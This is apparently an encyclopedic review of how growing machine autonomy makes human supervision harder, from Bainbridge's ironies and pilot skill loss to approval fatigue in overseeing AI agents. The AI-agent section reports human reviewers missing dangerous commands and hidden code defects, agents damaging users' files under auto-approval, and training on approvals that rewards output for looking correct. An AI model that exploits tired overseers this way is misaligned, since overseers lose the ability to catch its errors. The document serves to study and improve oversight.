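# Paradoxes of increasing machine autonomy in human-machine teams

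## What machine autonomy means and how the paradoxes were first stated

Machine autonomy is a machine's capacity and permission to act without outside control. Engineers usually increase it to relieve people of work, but since at least the 1970s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems) have described cases in which more autonomy makes the remaining human work harder. Some of the first cases came from the process industries. In an automated chemical plant, an operator sits in a control room while a controller holds temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. Most shifts are quiet, but when a fault arises that the controller cannot correct, the operator has to find out what is wrong and either steady the process by hand or shut it down.

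Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm is at a disadvantage because they don't have that time. Researchers now call this feel for the process *situation awareness*, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who has only been watching may have little of it, and the automatic controller can reduce it further by working as intended. The controller keeps correcting for a drifting temperature, so the readings look normal until the drift becomes too large for it to correct.

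### Two senses of autonomy

The controller in this plant is an example of automation, a machine carrying out a function that a person used to perform. Calling it autonomous adds a claim about its independence. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) points out that everyday speech mixes two kinds of independence. The first is self-sufficiency, or how well a machine can do its task unaided. French speakers use *autonome* in a similar sense for a person who can live without help. The second is self-directedness, or how far people allow the machine to act without instruction or approval. A political region is autonomous in a similar sense when outsiders do not govern it.

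Neither property implies the other, because a machine may be able to do a job that its owners will not let it do alone, or be allowed to do alone a job that it cannot do. *Autonomy Reconsidered* (Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, 2021) reports that many definitions of robot autonomy similarly combine what the robot can do with its relationship to a human partner. That relationship is easy to overlook because the Greek roots of "autonomy" mean self-government. Yet most of the machines relevant here belong to a human-machine team, a group of people and machines whose tasks depend on each other and which must coordinate to reach a shared goal. The plant operator and the controller are such a team, even if nobody designed them as one.

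Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two properties on a square, with self-sufficiency on the horizontal axis and self-directedness on the vertical axis, and label each corner with a problem. Where both are low, the problem is *burden*. The machine has few capabilities and little permission to act on its own, so people still do the work. Designers add machine capabilities mainly to reduce this burden.

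*Under-reliance* occurs when a machine has high ability but little permission to act on its own. NASA's early Mars rovers could act on their own in some ways, but the agency did not fully trust these capabilities. Since a mistake could have ended the mission, a sizeable team of engineers directed the rovers in detail from Earth. The reverse error, *over-trust*, is letting a machine act freely in a situation that exceeds its ability. For example, managers might let a plant controller built for steady running handle start-up as well.

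Both errors appear in the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by independent advisers to the US Secretary of Defense. The advisers found that the armed forces underused proven functions such as automated take-off and landing, and automatic return to base when an aircraft loses communications. They also found that more autonomous platforms had introduced new ways to fail, some of which had led to deaths from friendly fire.

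The top right corner holds machines that are highly capable and free to use their capability. Bradshaw and colleagues label it "not well understood". Ability and permission are in balance here, as they are in the burden corner, so a designer who raises the two together avoids both under-reliance and over-trust. But people may no longer be able to follow what the machine is doing. David Woods, one of the article's authors, uses the phrase "strong silent automation" for a machine that acts powerfully without giving people any of the signals they need to predict it or step in. In the article's terms, a human or machine team player must be able to observe, understand and predict what the others are doing.

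The square sorts problems, but its axes have no units. A machine's place in it can also change, because self-sufficiency depends on the situation. Bradshaw and colleagues note that a home thermostat does its narrow job well but was not built to serve as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Similarly, the plant controller is self-sufficient on a quiet night. If a pump then fails in a way the controller's designers did not foresee, the controller becomes less able to manage the plant but is still permitted to do as much as before, so it is over-trusted even though nobody decided to trust it more.

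### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers ranked machines by their independence long before anyone drew this square. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. Their ten-level scale became the standard way to describe how a person and a computer divide a decision.

At level 1 the person does everything until handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 the computer carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it. From level 7 upward the computer does the whole job. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at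 level 8, and only when its own rules require it at level 9. At level 10 the computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

This scale treats a task as one decision. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the task into four stages, each of which designers can automate to a different extent. A hospital patient whose condition may be worsening can serve to illustrate them:

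- **Information acquisition:** a bedside monitor records pulse, blood pressure and oxygen.
- **Information analysis:** software combines the readings into an estimate of the patient's risk.
- **Decision selection:** a program recommends a drug and a dose.
- **Action implementation:** an infusion pump delivers the drug.

A ward might automate monitoring almost entirely and still have a nurse start the pump. Researchers often combine levels and stages into a *degree of automation*, which ranks how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to acting on it. The degree ranges from low for a system that only displays readings to high for one that also interprets them, chooses a dose and delivers it.

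### Why critics reject levels as a development plan

By 2012 the US military services had turned such scales into roadmaps, with each level as a milestone toward a more advanced vehicle. The Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to abandon the practice. The board believed program managers had mistaken Sheridan's scale for a sequence of development steps, when he had offered it as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer were interacting at a given moment.

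The Board's main argument was that a vehicle on a mission has no single level of autonomy. It performs many functions, some at the same time, and the division of labour between human and machine can differ between functions and change from one phase of the mission to the next. A drone might hold its course unaided while an operator aims its camera and a commander approves each new target.

The Board's second argument was that milestones for computer functions draw designers' attention to the computer and away from the people working with it. It blamed this for brittle designs, which perform well under the conditions their makers foresaw and badly outside them. The services then had to fill the gaps with extra staff. Instead of using levels, the Board proposed that designers examine three things: which decisions fall to which rank, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how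 the division of labour changes over the mission; and what trade-offs each new capability creates elsewhere. One of its examples is giving up resilience for precision. An algorithm can be optimal only for situations that someone has modelled, and commanders who come to rely on its precision tend to work closer to the limit, with less room for surprises.

Bradshaw and colleagues doubt that the levels can be ranked. An insulin pump that adjusts a dose from one measurement without approval has much more freedom than a program that interprets a whole scan but needs a radiologist's approval, though the program does a much more complex task. Which is "higher" depends on whether one is ranking ability or permission, and a single scale hides that choice. Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels encourage the belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the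 work. In their account, automating a subtask changes what everyone else has to do. A household robot may do many things on its own, but somebody now has to set its goals and monitor its progress.

These two critiques are not fully independent, because Bradshaw's group wrote in response to the Board's report and quotes it at length, and the Board cites earlier work by Woods. Neither document reports a test of whether teams that drop levels build better systems. Some support comes from Jamieson and Skraaning, who are closer to the experiments. Replying to a paper by David Kaber, they agreed with him that models of types and levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions diverge from real-life observations. They wanted the field to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems of real operating environments.

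The scales are still useful for concisely recording what a machine did in an experiment, and the degree of automation lets researchers compare experiments. But as a guide to designing systems, they leave out most of what the operator in the control room would want to know.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's 1983 paper predates both the square and the dispute over levels, and it gives a more general account of the operator's predicament than either. The five-page paper reports no new experiment and draws on earlier studies of process control and the flight deck. Its timing helped. Investigators found that operator errors had played a part in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and after the accident managers, designers and regulators called for systems without human operators, as Strauch (2017) recounts in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge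 was among those who explained why removing operators would not eliminate human error.

Bainbridge defined an irony as a set of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected", and a paradox as a "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded statement". Her ironies start with the designer, who may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating problems. She could not say how major. People who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them, partly because some kinds of error are reported more readily than others and people disagree about where an error came from.

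The other irony in the designer's attitude is that the operator must still do whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and perhaps little support for any of them. In a plant, these tasks are watching the controller and taking over from it. Bainbridge argued that people are poor at watching for rare events and that skills fade without use, so automation leaves the operator badly prepared for the work that remains. She described a paradox in which automating the process gives the operator a task "which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is already running the process.

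This conflicted with the usual method of dividing work, known to engineers as the Fitts list, which gives each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Bainbridge, like several writers before her, thought the method was no longer sufficient because it treats each task separately. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. In a manually run plant, for example, routine adjustments also keep operators informed and in practice. She thought the job left to the operator after automation, which was boring but very responsible, was among the worst kinds of job. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

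All of this assumes that the operator stays. Bainbridge expected this because automating some modes of operation costs more than the product justifies, and because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, and did not insist on a human in every role.

Thirty-four years later, Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, judged the issues Bainbridge raised still unresolved. One of his cases is a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into an automatic navigation system. The ship began to wander. To silence the alarms, they raised the limit on how sharply the system could turn, which gave the rudder more range and made the wandering worse. About 17 minutes after first engaging the system, they handed the watch to the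 second mate and left the bridge. As the turns grew, the second mate took the wheel himself, as training recommends. He did not know about the settings, and his steering set off widening swings. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Bainbridge had predicted a very similar failure, in which a person who takes over may set the process swinging and then cannot easily tell whether the system or his own corrections are at fault.

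Strauch was struck even more by the repetition of one error. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, pilots of three airliners left their speed to an automatic throttle on the approach to landing and failed to notice that it was not holding the speed they had chosen. Such repetition is rare because airlines worldwide read accident reports, and the industry normally changes its training or procedures after each one.

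Strauch chose accidents that fit Bainbridge's theory, so they cannot show how common the problem is. He also reported that flying had become safer: two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States when Bainbridge wrote, but by the time of Strauch's paper the country's most recent fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. He attributed the improvement partly to better training, procedures and oversight, and partly to more reliable hardware and software, including systems that warn pilots of terrain ahead. Automation has thus helped make flying much safer, but some of the accidents that still happen are of the kind Bainbridge described. Strauch doubted that this would change soon. He reasoned that regulators and the public will insist on having people there to deal with anomalies as long as developers cannot credibly promise a system free of them,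 and that Bainbridge's ironies will persist as long as people remain in that role.

Her paradox contains several tensions. When a machine rarely fails, its supervisor has little reason to keep checking it and gets little practice at correcting it or taking over. When it does fail, the supervisor may have only seconds to understand the emergency. More automation can improve ordinary performance but make failures worse, and a machine that needs less help can be a worse teammate. People who merely approve a machine's decisions may still be blamed for them. Removing the operator resolves some of these tensions, but the system still depends on other people.

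## Why reliable machines are poorly supervised

The better an automated system works, the longer its supervisor waits for a failure and the easier that failure is to miss. Researchers have found several reasons for this, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. For example, a rest break can help a tired operator, but not one who lacks the knowledge to judge the machine's decisions.

### Attention in long quiet periods

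During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well radar operators kept noticing faint signals. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) counts it among the most robust findings in attention research.

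Bainbridge used Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and an operator will monitor a dependable alarm no better than a dependable automatic controller. Operators were traditionally made to log the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

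The University of Chichester's *Human attention has natural limits* summarises Sharpe's studies of lifeguards, which found that detection became markedly worse after 10 to 30 minutes of monitoring. Experienced lifeguards noticed more than novices, but the decline occurred at every level of experience.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. On one account, watching uses up mental resources faster than the brain can replenish them, so the observer becomes less sensitive to the signal. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that this does not adequately explain the decline, and that it may have causes other than lost sensitivity. Fraulini et al. (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that this argument left out crucial findings from more than 70 years of experiments. The answer could affect how employers organise the work, because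 breaks should help people whose mental resources have run down but may do less for people who have become reluctant to report a doubtful signal.

### What people learn from a machine that keeps working

Most supervisors have other tasks besides monitoring, and this creates a problem that boredom cannot explain. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

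When participants monitored an automated routine while doing manual tasks, those whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. Monotony is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should have most affected the people with the least to do. Participants with other tasks probably formed a settled view of the routine and shifted their attention to the manual work.

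This experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability, and some of the steady routines were consistently poor. Although it is often taken as proof that people neglect reliable machines, it is better evidence that they stop checking predictable ones. In practice, reliability and predictability often go together, since a machine that almost never fails is also very predictable.

Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect *complacency*, which here means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. A low detection rate alone does not establish complacency, because it does not show how much checking was warranted. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* therefore calculated how often an ideal operator would look at the automated task in a similar flight simulation, and assigned a penalty to departures from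 that ideal. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. Their objection is reasonable, because an operator can check each display at sensible intervals and still be looking at another one when the failure happens.

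*Automation bias* is the separate error of following a machine's advice, or its silence, despite evidence that the machine is wrong. A complacent nurse does not check the patient because the infusion pump has always been right. A nurse with automation bias sees the patient getting worse and still gives the dose that the program recommends. Making people check more often may reduce complacency without reducing automation bias.

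Both errors appear in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 employees of a large technology firm using an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks, here by operating a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it without checking the browser, which showed only two. Another was using the agent to compare ticket prices for an aquarium and noticed that it was not on the official website. The participant remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

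### Checking a machine that decides better

Even a fully attentive and unbiased supervisor would face Bainbridge's third difficulty, which is that operators are asked to check a controller that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging them, which is why Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

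Suppose the controller in a chemical plant suddenly raises a temperature. It may be faulty, or it may be responding correctly to a combination of readings that nobody could work through in time. Overriding every surprising change would lose the benefit of the controller, but an operator who accepts them all is no longer supervising it.

One solution Bainbridge saw was to have the computer make decisions by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow. This makes the plant somewhat less efficient but lets the operator supervise the computer. Checking also adds to the operator's work. In a 1980 study she cites, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

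Her argument is strongest where checking a decision means making it again, but many decisions can be checked more easily. A computer may need hours to produce a staff timetable, but a manager can quickly see whether it sends one driver to two places at once. People may also have information the computer lacks, such as that a maintenance crew is working on a pipe. In such cases a supervisor can usefully check results and limits without being able to match the machine's reasoning.

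### When less checking is a reasonable use of time

Because checks take time, a sensible supervisor will not check everything. A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile, and why a better machine can still lead to more harm. The figures are invented for illustration. Imagine a pharmacist who can check each prescription that a program writes. A check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

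where *p* is the chance that the prescription contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss if nobody finds it, and *c* the cost of checking. Let *d* be 0.8, *L* 1,000 and *c* 4. A check then saves 800 × *p* on average, which is more than 4 only if *p* is above 0.005, or one error in 200 prescriptions.

Suppose an update lowers the program's error rate from 0.006 to 0.0049. Before the update, the pharmacist checks every prescription and misses a fifth of the errors. After it, checking is no longer worth the effort, so the pharmacist stops.

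| Average per prescription | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 0.006 | 0.0049 |
| Does the pharmacist check? | Yes | No |
| Loss from undetected errors | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| Cost of checking | 4.0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The program makes 18% fewer errors, but the loss from undetected errors is about four times as high. The pharmacist's decision to stop checking is still reasonable by total cost, which has fallen slightly. But the pharmacy saves the cost of checking, while the patients bear the errors. Without checks, the error rate would have to fall to 0.0012, a fifth of its original value, for patients to be as safe as they were when a pharmacist checked the worse program.

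Real supervisors don't know *p* and have to estimate it from experience. A program that makes an error in one prescription out of 100, twice the rate at which checking stops being worthwhile, still has a better than one-in-three chance of getting 100 in a row right. A pharmacist who stops checking after such a run is complacent by the definition above, even if the decision felt reasonable. If long error-free periods also dull the pharmacist's attention and *d* drops to 0.4, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.01 instead of 0.005, so poor checking becomes a reason to give up checking. However, a drug for which an error would cost 10,000 is worth a careful check even if the program gets only one prescription in 1,000 wrong, so it makes more sense to vary the checks with the cost of an error than to stop them.

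Some people already reason in roughly this way. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked its output more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the system do well. Several had deliberately chosen to check less. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, including one whose AI system had cited an article that did not exist.

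### Drivers who supervise their cars

Partially automated cars make ordinary drivers into supervisors. The car steers and controls its speed in certain conditions, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take control at any time. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, studied how drivers respond by pooling 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, all compared partial automation with manual driving. The pooled results are in standard units, in which 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

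Overall, mental workload hardly differed between manual driving and driving with automated steering and pedals (0.04, with a margin of error that included zero), but the measures disagreed. Drivers reacted slightly more slowly to test signals when the automation was on. Researchers usually read this as a sign of higher workload, but a driver may also react slowly because they have stopped paying attention. Physiological measures such as heart rate showed no difference. In the five studies that gave drivers a side task in both conditions, drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding (0.58).

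The results for where drivers looked were clearer. With automation on, drivers looked less at the road and more at other things, a medium-sized difference of 0.51. They looked more at the instrument panel, which might have been part of supervising the car, but also at other places off the road.

Evidence that drivers took up side tasks, such as using a phone, was weaker. The pooled difference was 0.28, but it came mostly from three groups of drivers in simulators, where it was 0.76. In the road studies it was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that researchers had left unremarkable results on workload and side tasks unpublished, but no such signs for the results on where drivers looked.

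Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away because supervising bores them and they want something to do. Learning may also matter. In two of the road studies, drivers who already had experience with these systems gave more attention to side tasks while the automation was on. This fits the idea that people check a machine less as they get used to it, although people who like to do other things while driving may also be more likely to buy such cars.

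None of this measures crashes. Guidelines from the US road safety regulator treat a task as distracting when it takes single glances of more than two seconds away from the road, or more than 12 seconds in total. An average for all glances does not show how often drivers exceed those limits. But the person supervising an Uber test car was looking away from the road shortly before it killed a pedestrian in 2018.

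### The argument about AI agents

AI agents have brought the job of supervising machines into offices. A coding agent, for instance, writes programs, runs commands and changes files on its user's computer. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before doing something that could cause damage. These prompts are a form of human oversight, which is any arrangement that lets people monitor, approve, correct or stop a machine.

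In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that under this arrangement "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier research on automation and on people's use of AI, and reports no new measurements.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of an agent must do their own work while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe and what it might lead to. An agent that keeps asking for permission produces *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The amount of material makes this worse. To follow an agent properly, a user would have to read its plans, its written reasoning, the tools it chose and the exact instructions it gave them, as well as the finished product. Agents generate this material faster than a person can read it. Mitchell and colleagues also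 expect overseers to lose the skills and critical judgement they need for the job.

Their most distinctive claim is that training can discourage careful review. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents by how many tasks users accept as complete. A tired user may approve a plan because it is well written. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make users less likely to review the next plan carefully. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is an unreliable sign of correctness.

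*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a related argument about using AI agents for AI safety research. An agent that learns from systematically flawed human judgements will repeat the flaws, and later reviewers are unlikely to catch them because they share the original judges' blind spots. The paper adds that agents may make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers may not recognise, and that training on human feedback rewards work for looking correct to human judges.

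Both papers describe a mechanism, but neither measures it in a deployed system. A simpler version could arise without retraining. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A tool that used past approvals to decide what it may do without asking could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as consent.

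### What people catch and what they approve

Measurements from 2026, the simplest of which are approval rates, can be used to test parts of this argument. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a figure of 97%. These rates prove little by themselves, because most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. Users' rejection of 39% of the agent's *plans* is more telling, because people seem willing to disagree when a decision is large enough to think about.

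Measuring how often people catch errors requires knowing where the errors are. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue would predict. Each tester saw only one such command, so the drop compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. The testers were also working in an artificial environment without risk to their own files, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. People might well be more careful with their own projects, but they would have to be much more careful for the prompts to be a strong safeguard.

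Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents caused with users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting that some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do. For example, a short request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

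Finished work is also hard to check. In a controlled experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not reveal. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the misses with a confidence rating, participants were confident or very confident that the code met every requirement. They readily recognised that something was wrong when the tests failed visibly.

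A visible failure also seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is at most weak evidence.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over roughly the same period, so the reviewers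 were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had merely learned that the code was good could have kept inspecting it as closely as before. That inference is doubtful, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on and, as the checking example shows, can justify less inspection. The agents received updates during the study and nobody measured the quality of their code, so the figures fit both explanations.

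Together, these measurements are good evidence that people catch few of an agent's less obvious errors, and some evidence that they catch fewer as the number of prompts grows. They do not show that overseeing agents weakens a person's abilities over months or years, which Mitchell and colleagues infer largely from other uses of AI and automation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on oversight is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

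### Whether people, tools or better agents will solve the problem

Mitchell and colleagues reply to three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and will fade as people adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, but an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a longer plan is under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt.

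The programming experiment partly supports both sides. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Yet people with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest, while skilled programmers did better than beginners. People may therefore be able to adapt if they are shown what they missed, but this often doesn't happen in everyday use of an agent.

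Mitchell and colleagues accept in part that better explanations and records will let users see what they need to see, but reply that explanations still require the attention that users are short of, and can create unwarranted trust. Experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support this. When 12 people judged answers from a web agent, they recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The numbers are small and the displays were tested on different questions. In another study of 12 people, an improved interface helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

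The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have made agents reliably follow human intentions. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has yet shown that this is possible, and that training on people's preferences cannot be enough if those people prefer fluent and agreeable output. They suggest that organisations instead protect the overseer's attention, for example with fewer and larger decisions, regular breaks, reviewers who do not benefit from approving the work, and deliberate errors that test whether the overseer is still alert. They acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Bainbridge had also warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

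Anthropic instead handed most of the approvals to a second AI system, which blocks commands it judges dangerous. In the study where human testers stopped 13.6% of the commands, this system stopped 89%, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. In an earlier test, a previous version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic described that version as arguably a step backwards for anyone who was already reviewing every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so they make fewer decisions, but these are the ones where mistakes would do the most harm.

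## How automation weakens the skills needed when it fails

Automation takes away the routine work that kept operators in practice. Suppose a plant has 20 faults a year that need a person at the controls, and five crews share them, so each crew handles about four. Engineers then improve the controller until such a fault occurs only once every two years, and each crew now handles one about every ten years. The engineers probably automated the common faults first, because they understood those best, so the faults that still need a person are likely to be unfamiliar. Bainbridge argued that an operator who takes over during such a fault needs more skill than usual, because the process is already behaving abnormally and may need unusual actions to control it.

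### Control, diagnosis and judgement

When operators stop controlling a process manually, disuse particularly damages their judgement of how much to adjust and when. Bainbridge cited studies in which operators moved a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible and the output moved smoothly to the new level, while under inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Operators who have lost their judgement through disuse have to wait to see the effect of each correction before making the next.

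Diagnosing a fault depends more on knowing how the plant behaves. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it. Bainbridge compared unused knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since.

Judging a machine's output draws on similar knowledge. To decide whether a sudden rise in temperature makes sense, the operator must know what the process should be doing at that point. People can lose this ability without noticing, because nothing tests it while the machine's output is correct.

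Bainbridge thought that such knowledge develops only when people use it and see the results, and that classroom teaching achieves little without practical exercises. The first supervisors of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and she therefore warned that the new systems might be "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A plant's early record under automation may look better than its later record will, because its first supervisors had learned by running it manually.

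People who learned a task before it was automated can lose the skill, while those who come later may never acquire it. A refresher course may be enough to restore a lost skill, but someone who never had it must learn it from the beginning. To show that a skill was lost, researchers have to compare people with their earlier selves, while showing that it never formed requires comparing learners who had the machine with learners who did not.

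### Airline pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of its automation switched off. The seven captains and nine first officers had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. A second pilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

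To test manual control, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route in three ways: on autopilot, by hand with a *flight director* (a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make), and by hand from the basic instruments alone. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying by hand from the basic instruments alone. Their hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. On hand-flown arrivals, they left the assigned course once in 96 assignments. They strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 10 of 96, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, but this difference was not statistically reliable. Speed control was weaker when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

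The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route, so the pilots had to work from charts and radio beacons on the ground. All 16 had learned this method early in their careers, but none still practised it. All but one tuned the first beacon correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment. Their errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude on the chart, seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of the flight in their heads and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual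 work".

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. Every pilot noticed that something was wrong with a lagging altimeter, but the five who did not compare it with the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit all strayed from their altitude. The airspeed test was hard because every airspeed reading in the cockpit became false. Of the 16 pilots, 15 followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times.

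Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that found a similar split. Pilots who trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but were significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations. The 747 pilots had never stopped flying, which suggests that time in the cockpit does not preserve a mental skill if a computer does the work that requires it.

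However, the researchers tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group from less automated aircraft, so their results show which skills were weak but not how much any had declined. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots can maintain the skill by actively following what the computer does. But some pilots may have been less attentive on the day of the test.

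### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious tissue on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are better protected against cancer.

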